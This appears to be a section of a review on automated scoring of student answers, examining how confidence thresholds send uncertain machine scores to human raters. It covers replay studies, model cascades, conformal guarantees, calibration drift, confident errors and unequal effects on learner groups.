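Funayama and colleagues set λ at 0.2, so a score on a 16-point question is a critical error if it is off by 4 points or more. Human raters make such errors too. On 600 answers that two people had scored, the two scores differed by this much on 38 (6.3%). The rate was 15.5% with λ at 0.1 and 1.2% with λ at 0.3. They suggest a smaller λ for an entrance examination than for everyday school tests.

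The data came from six Japanese exam questions. Each question had 1,600 answers for training the engine, 200 for setting the threshold, and 200 for testing. The next table shows the results for the trust score, the confidence measure based on the distance to similar training answers. The error counts are averages over five training runs, so they are not whole numbers.

| Question | QWK between two raters | Answers accepted | Critical errors among them |
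|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 47.8% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 52.0% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 14.4% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 32.5% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 27.6% | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 27.1% | 1.2 |

The paper's main result, that an engine can score about half of the answers without a critical error, holds only for the best question. On average, the engine kept 34% of its scores. Question 1 had no critical errors among about 96 accepted answers, but this is too few to show that the true rate is zero, because a rate of 3% would also produce no errors about one time in twenty.

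The accepted scores were still good. Across all six questions, about 2.6 of 403 were critical errors, or 0.6%. That is a tenth of the rate between human raters, although the human figure includes difficult answers as well as easy ones. Coverage was highest on the two questions where raters agreed most and lowest where they agreed least. The engine's largest probability was a less dependable measure of confidence than the trust score. With it, the rule accepted 62% of the answers to question 2 but only 1.5% of those to question 5.

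An engine can have a high QWK and still make critical errors. On question 1 the engine had a QWK of 0.95 over all 200 test answers, yet between 1.5% and 2% of its scores were critical errors. Funayama and colleagues chose each threshold to exclude critical errors on the 200 validation answers, but on four of the six questions some critical errors in the test answers still passed the threshold. They say it is still unknown how to set a threshold that guarantees no critical errors.

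### Aiming at a level of quality

In their 2022 replay, Funayama and colleagues set the threshold to meet a target for the average error in the final scores. They tested four targets, between 0.04 and 0.16 in root mean square error, on 10 English and 17 Japanese questions. In most settings, the error on new answers was close to the target. The three confidence measures they tried met the targets about equally well.

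Because the stored scores have no error, the target is easier to meet than it looks. All of the error comes from the accepted scores, so

(error in final scores)² = coverage × (error in accepted scores)²

If the engine keeps a quarter of its scores, their error can be twice the target, because the human scores that replace the rest count as perfect. With a target of 0.04, the error in the machine scores could be 0.08. A programme that wants a certain quality for each student who gets a machine score should set the target on the accepted scores.

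Funayama and colleagues also divided the questions by how well human graders agreed. At the strictest target, coverage was twice as high on the questions with more agreement. On the questions with less agreement, the actual error was lower than the target allowed. They attribute this to mistakes in some of the human scores used to set the threshold. When a confident and correct machine score conflicted with a wrong human one, it counted as an error and raised the threshold. Inconsistent human scoring therefore reduced coverage without making the accepted scores worse. They suggest that, before the threshold is set, a person should recheck the stored human score wherever a confident machine score disagrees with it.

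### Choosing answers by their effect on the result

A candidate on the oral test that Singla and colleagues used cares about the overall score, and many errors on single answers don't change it. They therefore compared three ways of spending a fixed number of human readings. Besides the random rule, they tried "uncertainty sampling", which favours answers whose machine score belongs to a level that the engine often gets wrong. Their own method, "reward sampling", favours answers for which a correction would probably change the candidate's overall score. It looks up how likely each other score is, given the machine's score, and adds up the changes:

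expected reward = sum over possible scores of (probability of that score) × (change in the overall score)

If five of a candidate's answers have similar scores and the sixth is far higher, correcting the sixth could move the overall score, so it is more likely to get a human reading. The engine that started at 66% gave these results:

| Answers that people score | Random | Uncertainty sampling | Reward sampling |
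|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| 20% | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| 40% | 78% | 80% | 88% |

The values in this table are too high, for the reason given above, but the comparison between columns is fair if raters are about equally accurate on all the answers. Reward sampling with 20% of the answers did better than random sampling with 40%. Uncertainty sampling was hardly better than random sampling. It gives every answer with the same machine score the same probability of a human reading, so it can't separate clear answers from ambiguous ones with that score. Confidence estimates for individual answers might have done better, but Singla and colleagues did not test them.

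### Replays with language models

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, also used the stored human scores to retrain the engine. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, on several thousand graded answers and corrected its confidence with temperature scaling. Answers whose confidence falls below the threshold get the stored human grade. Before the model grades the next batch, it is retrained on those grades, mixed with older training answers so that it doesn't forget them.

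The paper reports that the system scored 35% to 65% of answers automatically at a QWK of 0.80 or more. The results by batch support a narrower claim because the table leaves out the first batches, which the model graded before any retraining.

| Collection | Scale | Accepted | QWK on accepted answers | QWK on deferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMI (data mining course) | 0 to 5, 8 or 10 | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
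| SciEntsBank, batch 2 | 0 to 4 | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| SciEntsBank, batch 3 | 0 to 4 | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| SciEntsBank, batch 4 | 0 to 4 | 47.5% | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| EngSAF (engineering), batch 2 | 0 to 2 | 92.2% | 0.693 | 0.070 |
| EngSAF, batch 3 | 0 to 2 | 93.1% | 0.662 | 0.049 |
| EngSAF, batch 4, threshold 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| EngSAF, batch 4, threshold 0.8 | 0 to 2 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |

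QWK reaches 0.80 in only two rows, at 35% and 45% coverage. SciEntsBank was the hardest test because all 30 of its test questions were new to the model, and QWK never reached 0.80 there. DAMI and EngSAF mixed new answers to familiar questions with answers to new questions. Confidence separated better scores from worse ones in every row, though only slightly in the third batch of SciEntsBank.

The DAMI result is based on only 46 answers, 35.1% of a batch of 131. Raikote and colleagues credit the correction cycle with raising QWK there from 0.458 to 0.882. But the model had accepted 97.7% of the first 130 answers, which left only three for a teacher to correct. Three corrections can hardly explain such a jump, which probably came mostly from the older training answers, the recalibration and chance. Raikote and colleagues also compare the 0.882 with a QWK of 0.669 for the same model with training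 alone. But the 0.669 covers all the test answers and the 0.882 only a third of one batch, so much of the difference comes from leaving out the hard answers.

*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2027) describes a later system for the same data mining course, in which a teacher grades part of the current exam and the model learns from those grades before scoring the rest. The replay used 976 answers to 45 questions from a 2025 exam, with 657 for training, 139 for calibration and 180 for testing. Raikote and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.50 before the test. At that threshold, 29 of the 180 answers (16.1%) went to the teacher, including 9 of the 12 whose scores were off by two marks or more.

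The model's scores exactly matched the teacher's on 82.1% of the 151 accepted answers and 34.5% of the 29 deferred ones. Without a threshold, they would have matched on 74.4% of all 180 answers. The threshold caught 75% of the large errors, but there were only 12, so the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

Raikote and colleagues also give results for two other thresholds, from which one can work out what each additional reading achieves.

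| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Exact agreement on accepted answers | Large errors caught | Wrong scores among the added readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 78.9% | 8 of 12 | 12 of 19 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 82.1% | 9 of 12 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 86.6% | 11 of 12 | 10 of 24 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 24 readings and removes 10 wrong scores. If the teacher scored 10% of those 24 answers wrong, the change would avoid about 7.6 errors overall. At $1 per reading, each error avoided would cost about $3, so the threshold of 0.50 is too low unless a wrong score costs less than that.

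The 16.1% also leaves out most of the teacher's work, because the 796 answers used for training and calibration needed human grades too. Including the 29 deferred answers, the teacher would have graded 825 of the 976, or 85%. The method saves far more work in a large exam. If there were 5,000 answers to the same questions, with 796 still graded for training and calibration and the same deferral rate for the rest, the teacher would grade about 29% of them.

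Two further studies tested ways of selecting answers but leave the effect of a threshold less clear. Korthals and colleagues had three language models repeatedly grade the work of 46 students on 130 open questions and coding exercises, and flagged the grades that varied so that humans could regrade them. They report that this made grading substantially more reliable and efficient. They also suggest that strong enough models might not need human review. A replay can't settle that question, because when the model's grade and the stored grade differ, it can't show which is right.

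Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Automated Assessment of Student-Drawn Scientific Models*, scored drawings in which middle school pupils explained, for example, how dye spreads in hot and cold water. They had 3,576 drawings for six questions, and experts had rated each drawing as beginning, developing or proficient. Their engine scores 20 slightly altered copies of each drawing, such as crops and rotations, and averages the probabilities from the 15 copies with the most decisive predictions. Accuracy averaged 78.9% and ranged from 65.9% to 85.2% across questions. The same model without the altered copies reached 76.6%.

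Fang and colleagues propose a threshold for sending drawings to teachers, but they do not report coverage or accuracy at any threshold. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.649 between average confidence and accuracy across the rating levels, so the engine tended to be more accurate on the kinds of drawing where it was more confident. But a threshold has to separate right scores from wrong ones among drawings of the same kind, and this correlation doesn't show whether confidence can do that.

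### One physics exam, three grading systems

*What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compares three generations of AI grading on the same handwritten exam, given in thermodynamics at ETH Zurich in January 2024. Teaching assistants had graded the exam by hand, and 252 students allowed the use of their work. The 2024 system turned the handwriting into text and scored that text ten times. The 2025 system also worked from text but scored each rubric item separately. The 2026 system gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the scanned exam along with the questions, solutions and rubric.

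Each system had its own rule for leaving work to a person, so their confidence filters are very different:

- In 2024, the filter kept a whole exam if its ten scores varied little and its total was above one point.
- In 2025, it kept a judgment on a rubric item if it fitted the pattern that a statistical model expected, given the student's ability and the difficulty of the item. The stricter versions kept only judgments that gave credit.
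- In 2026, the model itself flagged parts of the exam for review, for instance because the handwriting was illegible or the student gave conflicting final answers.

Kortemeyer measures agreement with R², the share of the variation in the AI scores that a straight-line relation to the human scores accounts for. It is 1 if the AI scores, plotted against the human scores, all lie on a line.

| System | Work kept | R² on all work | R² on kept work |
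|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 84.1% of exams (212 of 252) | 0.459 | 0.491 |
| 2025 | 80% of judgments | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.724 |
| 2025, credited items only | 50% of judgments | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.908 |
| 2025, credited items only, strictest | 21% of judgments | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.959 |
| 2026 | 62.8% of judgments | 0.937 | 0.980 |

The 2024 filter removed 40 exams and barely improved agreement with the human scores on the rest. If the software misread a student's handwriting, all ten scores came from the same misreading and agreed with one another, so their agreement did not reveal the error. By 2026, the system's scores for all 252 exams agreed with the human scores far better than its 2024 scores for the 212 selected exams had. Improving the grading system therefore helped much more than filtering did. The 2026 system still gave higher scores than the teaching assistants, by nearly 2 points out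 of 69.5.

The R² values for kept work are hard to compare with each other or with those for all the work. In 2025 and 2026 the filter kept different amounts of work for different students, and Kortemeyer compares the AI's and the teaching assistants' points on the kept work alone. A student with fifteen kept parts will usually get more points from both the AI and the teaching assistants than a student with five, which raises R² even if they disagree about individual items. Kortemeyer gives an extreme example for the rule that kept only items the AI had credited: if the teaching assistants credited exactly half of the kept items in every exam, R² would be 1 even though half of the AI's judgments on those items were wrong.

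The 2025 figures also exclude any part on which the AI gave no points, because the student was assumed to have skipped it. Teaching assistants had given some credit on 43% of those parts, so the AI's zeros there were errors, and leaving them out made the system look better.

The 2026 filter has no threshold that a programme could adjust to accept more or less work, because the model either flags a part or doesn't. Coverage varied within the exam, from 45.7% on a problem about an aircraft engine to 71.7% on one about freeze-drying. Kortemeyer warns against reading the 62.8% as a saving in staff time, since checking a small feature of a diagram can take longer than checking a number.

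### Sending doubtful scores to a larger model

In a cascade, a larger language model takes the place of the human rater. A small, cheap model scores every answer, and the larger one rescores those on which the small model's confidence is low. A replay of a cascade counts the larger model's mistakes, so it avoids the flaw of treating every deferred answer as correctly scored.

Tyler Burleigh of Khan Academy, an online education provider, tested cascades in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* The data came from 1,200 conversations in which a chatbot asked high school students to explain their reasoning on one of four mathematics questions. Each conversation had one or two rubric criteria, for a total of 2,100 yes-or-no decisions. Three experts made each decision, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The small models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 after giving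 a verdict.

Burleigh tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and looked for the cheapest one that kept agreement within 0.02 of the larger model's. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which equals QWK for yes-or-no decisions. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Small and large model | Rescored | Kappa, small model alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone | Cascade minus large model | Cost saved |
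|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.819 | −0.017 (−0.039 to +0.005) | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 (0.73 to 0.79) | 0.770 | −0.007 (−0.020 to +0.005) | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 (0.75 to 0.81) | 0.810 | −0.026 (−0.042 to −0.010) | 81% |

The Claude cascade recovered about half of the gap between Haiku and Opus by rescoring 139 of the 2,100 decisions. The interval for its difference from using Opus for everything includes zero, so the test did not detect a loss. But the test doesn't rule out a loss of up to 0.039, about as large as the whole gap between the two models.

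The Gemini cascade did not get within 0.02 of the larger model at any threshold. Its small model's confidence took only three values, all close to 1, so a threshold could divide the decisions in at most two places. Even the highest threshold sent only 263 decisions to the larger model, and the remaining errors had the same confidence as the 1,800 or so decisions around them. GPT-5.4 nano's confidence varied but was too low overall, so its cascade rescored almost half of the decisions and saved less money.

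Choosing a better small model can help more than adding a cascade. Claude Haiku alone cost $1.64 per 1,000 decisions and had a kappa of 0.783. The GPT cascade cost about $3.50 and had a kappa of 0.763, although the intervals for the two overlap.

The low-confidence decisions were hard for the large models too. On the 139 that Haiku passed to Opus in the Claude cascade, Haiku's kappa was 0.21 and Opus's was 0.47. Haiku's kappa was 0.83 on the decisions it kept. If Burleigh had replaced the scores on those 139 with the stored human verdicts, as the other replays do, agreement on them would have been perfect by definition.

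Cascades save little money compared with the cost of human scoring. Opus cost $9.49 per 1,000 decisions and the Claude cascade about $2.27. That 76% saving is about $7, the cost of seven human readings at $1 each. Speed may matter more, because the student in a chat is waiting for the verdict. The Claude cascade cut the median time from 5.3 seconds to 2.1.

With three experts for each decision, Burleigh could also check whether confidence was lower where the experts disagreed, and found that it was for all three small models. The experts were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on 213.

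| Small model | Average confidence, unanimous | Average confidence, split | AUROC, unanimous | AUROC, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.876 | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.824 | 0.769 | 0.778 | 0.595 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.720 | 0.512 |

A confidence threshold will therefore also tend to pick out decisions on which people disagree. Among the split decisions, confidence hardly separated right verdicts from wrong ones, perhaps because the right verdict depended largely on which experts happened to judge it. If one of the three experts had scored each deferred decision instead of the majority, that expert would have disagreed with the majority on a third of the split decisions, compared with 3.4% of all decisions. Burleigh cautions that the link between confidence and disagreement may have a simple cause, such as the length of the conversation,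 which could make both people and models less certain.

Burleigh set the threshold on the same decisions it used to measure the result, which can make a rule look better than it is. A check that used separate data for the two steps gave almost identical kappas (0.804 instead of 0.802 for Claude). The narrow range of material is a bigger limitation. All seven criteria came from mathematics, and experts agreed well on each of them, with a kappa of at least 0.70.

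### Coverage and accuracy side by side

The next table shows the main results. For three of the collections, the results come from a favourable batch or question. The batch sizes for SciEntsBank and EngSAF are based on the assumption that Raikote and colleagues divided each collection's test answers into four equal parts.

| Replay | Size of test | Coverage | Agreement on accepted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
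| Mieskes and Padó, ASAP, five grades | 8,182 answers | 61% | 82% exact |
| Mieskes and Padó, SciEntsBank, right or wrong | 4,969 answers | 72% | 75% exact |
| Funayama and colleagues, best question | 200 answers | 48% | No critical errors |
| Funayama and colleagues, question with lowest coverage | 200 answers | 14% | 0.7% critical errors |
| Raikote and colleagues, DAMI | 131 answers | 35% | QWK 0.88 |
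| Raikote and colleagues, SciEntsBank, best batch | About 180 answers | 36% | QWK 0.76 |
| Raikote and colleagues, EngSAF, threshold 0.8 | About 435 answers | 45% | QWK 0.84 |
| Raikote and colleagues, CHiLLER | 180 answers | 84% | 82% exact |
| Kortemeyer, 2024 system | 252 exams | 84% of exams | R² 0.49 |
| Kortemeyer, 2026 system | 21,420 judgments | 63% of judgments | R² 0.98 |
| Burleigh, Claude cascade | 2,100 decisions | 93% | Kappa 0.83 |
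| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, SciEntsBank, large models | 10,804 answers | 31% | 90% exact |

The rows do not form a ranking because they use different scales and measures, and QWK and R² also depend on how widely the scores of the accepted answers are spread. Some samples are small. The 82% for CHiLLER has a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 88%, while the 82% for ASAP is precise to within about one percentage point.

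Results vary widely even between studies of the same collection. On SciEntsBank, with about 90% of the accepted scores right, coverage was 31% using confidence ratings generated by large models and 60% using Cong and colleagues' hybrid measure, which learned from human labels. CHiL(L)Grader used a scale from 0 to 4 instead of a yes-or-no verdict and was tested only on new questions, and its QWK on accepted answers ranged from 0.41 to 0.76 across batches. If a programme has no scored answers to a new question and wants 90% of the accepted scores to be right, it should expect coverage closer to 31% than to 60%.

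## Errors that a confidence threshold lets through

Most of the replays tested a threshold on a few hundred answers. A live programme applies it to thousands that nobody has scored, and the accepted scores can turn out less accurate than the replay suggested. Sometimes the difference is due to chance in the small sample, but the answers, the engine or the raters may also have changed.

### Thresholds set on too few answers

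Suppose a programme checks 150 accepted scores and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding none would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The check therefore rules out error rates above 2% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1.5%. For a sample of *n* scores without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A few errors in the sample raise the number of answers needed to show that the true rate is below a given limit:

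| Errors found | Accepted answers needed to show a rate below 5% | Accepted answers needed to show a rate below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 |

In the CHiLLER replay by Raikote and colleagues, the threshold let through 3 large errors among 151 accepted answers, a rate of 2%. The true rate could be as high as 5%.

A threshold that stops every error in the answers used to set it can still let errors through in new answers. Suppose a programme sets its threshold just above the most confident error among 200 scored answers, then applies it to 200 new ones. The most confident error among all 400 is equally likely to be in either batch, so there is a 50% chance that at least one new error passes. With 2,000 new answers, the chance is 91%. Funayama and colleagues set their thresholds this way in 2020, and critical errors passed on four of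 their six questions.

Calibration needs enough answers near the threshold, not just in total. Cong and colleagues, in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, calibrated on about 456 answers. If these were spread evenly over ten confidence bins, each bin would hold about 46, enough to measure an accuracy of 70% only to within 13 percentage points. Even after calibration, the model's stated confidence was too high in the middle of the range, where many thresholds lie.

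### Methods that guarantee an error limit

*Beyond the Score* (2025) applies conformal prediction to essays. From answers that have already been scored, the method produces a set of possible scores for a new essay that is guaranteed to contain the true score with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

In one simple version, for a question scored from 0 to 2, the programme takes 99 answers that people have scored and that the engine has not trained on. For each answer, it records 1 minus the probability that the engine gave to the human score. It sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.70. For a new answer, the set then includes every score whose probability is at least 0.30. The answer about Marta and the lighthouse has probabilities of 0.08, 0.55 and 0.37 for scores 0, 1 and 2, so its set is {1, 2}. A programme could accept a machine score only when the set contains a single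 score, and would then send this answer to a rater.

The guarantee holds because the new answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. So it has a 90% chance of ranking among the first 90, in which case the set contains its true score.

The guarantee that about 90% of sets contain the true score applies to all answers together, not to the accepted ones alone. Among 1,000 new answers, about 100 sets will miss the true score. A set that contains every possible score can't miss, so the misses fall among the smaller sets. If 600 answers have a single-score set and all 100 misses are among them, 17% of the accepted scores are wrong.

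In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) give guarantees for the cases that a system accepts. Their method computes an e-value for each new case, a number built so that its product with the unknown loss averages at most 1. If a programme accepts only scores with an e-value of at least 20, the loss on each accepted score is at most one twentieth of that product, so the average loss from accepted errors is at most 0.05 per answer. This average counts deferred answers as having zero loss, so if the programme accepts half the answers, the limit among accepted scores is 0.10. Bai and Jin tested their methods on drug discovery, health risk prediction and language models, but not on student answers.

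Both methods assume exchangeability, which means that a new answer could just as well have been one of the scored ones. They assume nothing else about the engine, so the guarantee is valid even if the engine is badly calibrated, though coverage will probably be low. The guarantee no longer holds if the programme changes the question or the students change.

*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) warns that conformal prediction may miss its target when people disagree about the right label. If one rater scored each calibration answer, the guarantee covers the score such a rater would give, not the score an expert would settle on.

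### New questions, new students and new models

The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* reports that machine scores get worse when the distribution of students' scores changes. The same change can make the engine's confidence wrong. Suppose an engine was trained on equal numbers of 1s and 2s and gives a certain type of answer a 2 with a confidence of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. In a weaker group of students, 2s are only a third as common as 1s. If the answers at each score point look the same as before, the odds fall to 4 to 3 and the correct confidence is 0.57, but the engine still reports 0.80.

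Calibration can fail on a new exam, even in the same course. Raikote and colleagues calibrated CHiLLER on earlier editions of a data mining course and found that it was overconfident on the 2025 exam. They had to recalibrate it on teacher-graded answers from that exam.

Their earlier system, CHiL(L)Grader, needed a different correction for each of three collections. Raikote and colleagues report that the best value of *T* in temperature scaling was 0.337 for the data mining course, 1.170 for SciEntsBank and 1.816 for the engineering questions. The engine's confidence in its score for Marta's student would be 0.76 with *T* at 0.337 and 0.46 with *T* at 1.816. A threshold of 0.60 would accept the score in the first case and defer it in the second, although the engine's raw output is the same.

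Korthals and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests of a threshold on new questions. Their confidence measure was the share of 20 repeated gradings that gave the same score. Using the 47 questions of one programming assignment, they tuned a threshold for each of 56 combinations of models and settings and took the median, 0.70. They then applied it unchanged to four other assignments. Human regrading of the flagged answers still improved accuracy, and it took 40% to 90% less time than grading everything by hand.

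The threshold therefore remained useful, but the wide range made the amount of human work hard to predict. The test was also fairly easy because the same 46 students in the same course wrote all the answers. In Alves and Vermeersch's study, the new questions came from different collections, and accuracy at a fixed threshold fell from 95% to 88%.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the questions. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) added a short instruction to be a strict grader. On one computer science exam, it pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models outside the range of acceptable error, and three of them stopped grading altogether. Two sentences telling the model to withhold credit caused the damage. On a second exam, taken from a machine learning course with 1,038 students, the same instruction made ten models worse but improved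 seven that had been marking too generously. A programme can't assume that a prompt tested on one exam will have the same effect on another. The researchers did not test confidence values, but a threshold chosen before such a change would be based on errors that the engine no longer makes in the same way.

The rubric is part of the prompt, so its wording can also cause errors. Korthals and colleagues used a rubric that took off a point if the student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero, and a model penalised students who wrote that you can't divide by 0. With that wording, 45% of the scores on the question were wrong. After they reworded the rubric, 14% were wrong across the tested models and settings.

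A model update may change the scale of the confidence values or remove them. In the tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 86% of the stated confidence values and token probabilities were above 0.8, so a threshold that sounds strict may send very few scores to a human rater. They advise setting thresholds relative to the values each model produces. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* notes that Claude models do not expose token probabilities and that GPT models provide them only when reasoning is turned off. A programme that relies on these probabilities may therefore have to find a new confidence measure when it changes models.

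### Confident errors

Recalibration and larger samples help set the right threshold, but they won't stop a wrong score with a confidence of 0.99, because any threshold low enough to be useful will accept it.

A model can give an unusual answer the wrong score with high confidence. The softmax divides all the probability among the permitted scores, leaving none for the possibility that the answer is unlike anything in the training data. Raikote and colleagues tested CHiLLER with an answer that only asked for full marks. A version of the engine that had not adapted enough to the course gave it full marks with maximum confidence. If students discovered such a trick, the error rate among accepted scores could rise quickly without any fall in confidence.

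The trust score has a similar weakness, because it uses only the ratio between two distances. A bizarre answer at distance 20 from answers scored 1 and distance 60 from all others gets a trust score of 0.75, higher than the 0.6 for an ordinary answer at distances 2 and 3. A programme needs a separate check for answers that are far from everything, like the flags Texas uses to send unusual answers to people.

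Repeated sampling misses errors that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied these errors in factual question answering. Nine models from two families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, answered each question once at the lowest randomness setting and 15 more times with some randomness. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all the responses meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, resampling will therefore probably miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

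The next table shows how well three detection methods separated right answers from wrong ones for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus the internal state of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

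The second model helped because different models tended to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Models often make the same mistakes in rubric scoring. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifier-like models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on material that included chemistry answers and essays by English learners. On the classifiers' most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time for Jev and 86.5% for the Decider. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%.

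The tasks probably explain part of the difference from Tan and colleagues' result. A rubric criterion has only a few levels, so two wrong verdicts coincide by chance more often than they would on a factual question, which has many possible wrong answers. The models also seem to read rubrics in a similar way to each other and differently from humans. On the learner essays, the average QWK was 0.38 between pairs of models in the Jev comparison and 0.18 between the models and the human labels. Some of the "errors" may be faults in the labels, as Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge, since almost half of the labels on those essays came from rounding an average exactly between two levels.

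Agreement between two models is weak evidence that a score matches the one people would give. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model, even when the best threshold was chosen in hindsight.

### Unequal effects on groups

Sending low-confidence scores to human raters can raise average accuracy and still widen the accuracy gap between groups of students. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) shows how. If an engine is less accurate for one group and often confident in its errors there, a higher threshold removes many errors for other students but few for that group, so the accuracy of accepted scores rises much more for the other students.

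In their setting, nobody answers the rejected cases. In a testing programme, raters score them, which can change the outcome. Suppose an engine scores 900 answers from group A with 85% accuracy and 100 answers from group B with 60% accuracy. Raters are right 90% of the time for both groups. The result depends on how many of group B's answers the threshold defers:

| | Answers deferred | Accuracy of engine alone | Accuracy of accepted scores | Accuracy of final scores |
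|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 of 900 | 85% | 95% | 94% |
| Group B, often deferred | 60 of 100 | 60% | 55% | 76% |
| Group B, rarely deferred | 10 of 100 | 60% | 60% | 63% |

If the threshold defers most of group B's answers, the gap in final accuracy between the groups shrinks from 25 percentage points to 18. If it defers few of them, the gap grows to 31 points, even though overall accuracy rises from 82.5% to 90.9%. Evaluators who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that routing had worked.

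The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) summarises the practical lesson from Jones and colleagues that the accuracy gap before any deferral is a strong indicator of the size of the gap afterwards. Evidence of such gaps in scoring comes mainly from language learners.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied answers to the California Science Test. Only 3.76% of the English learners' answers had high scores, and these made up less than 1% of all answers. Training minimises the average error, so each group influences the engine in proportion to its size, and the engine learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from fluent writers. It then tends to score good answers by English learners too low. Wang and colleagues measure this bias by taking the gap between the two groups' high-score rates in the engine's scores and subtracting the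 same gap in the human scores. For example, if people give high scores to 20% of fluent writers and 4% of learners, and the engine gives them to 21% and 2%, the gap grows from 16 points to 19, so the engine has added 3 points of bias.

Their remedy uses a language model to rewrite fluent writers' good answers in the style of English learners, then adds the rewritten answers to the training data. This reduced the bias about as much as collecting more real answers would have, and maintained overall accuracy.

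*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a language model on 12,100 TOEFL essays by writers with 11 first languages. The model was trained on 480 essays about two other topics. Among essays that the test's owner placed in the same proficiency band, the model gave higher scores to those by speakers of European languages than to those by speakers of East Asian languages. There were only three bands, so some of the difference could reflect real differences in quality within a band.

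None of these studies applied a confidence threshold, so they show unequal scoring but not how routing would affect it. An engine that scores a learner's content too low because of style could easily do so with high confidence, which would be the "rarely deferred" case in the table. Human raters may not remove the bias either. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) cites research suggesting that science teachers in the United States can expect less of English learners and assess them accordingly.

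### How routing changes the raters

The calculations so far treat a rater's accuracy as fixed, but a rater who sees the machine's score may follow it. CHiLLER shows the teacher its predicted grade, the words that influenced that grade and suggested feedback, and the teacher can confirm or correct the grade. Of the 29 answers it deferred in the replay, 19 had a wrong machine grade. If teachers confirmed 30% of those wrong grades, about 6 would remain after review. The replay can't show whether teachers would do this, because its human grades came from ordinary grading.

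Raters who adopt the engine's score when they can see it make the engine look better. If raters working alone would disagree with the engine on 15% of answers, but adopt its score in a third of those cases, measured agreement rises from 85% to 90%. Hiding the score avoids the problem. To test for this influence, a programme could hide the score for a random half of the answers and compare agreement between the halves. Reliably detecting a difference between 85% and 90% takes about 700 answers in each half.

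Raters who get only deferred answers rarely see a clear 0 or a clear 2, so their sense of the scale may drift, and an answer that would look weak in an ordinary batch may look good among doubtful ones. The best available figures on rater accuracy in a routing study don't measure this effect, because the four graders in the study by Korthals and colleagues scored every answer in the first assignment, in random order. They matched the most common human score on 82% to 92% of the answers. These figures slightly overstate their accuracy, because each grader's own score helped to determine the most common one.

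Korthals and colleagues allowed for human error in their replay by replacing each flagged machine score with the score of a randomly chosen grader. For a few students, this moved the overall grade further from the range of human grades, partly because a grader's mistake replaced a correct machine score.

Programmes can limit drift by mixing clear answers into the raters' work without labelling them. A random sample of accepted answers works well for this, and the programme needs one anyway to measure the engine's accuracy.

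### The size of the check sample

A programme learns little about the accepted answers by reading only the deferred ones. In the CHiLLER replay, the engine's score matched the teacher's on 34.5% of deferred answers and 82.1% of accepted ones. A programme that had read only the deferred answers would know the first figure but couldn't tell whether the second was 60% or 95%. It couldn't extrapolate from the answers just below the threshold either, because the engine also makes errors at confidence levels well above it.

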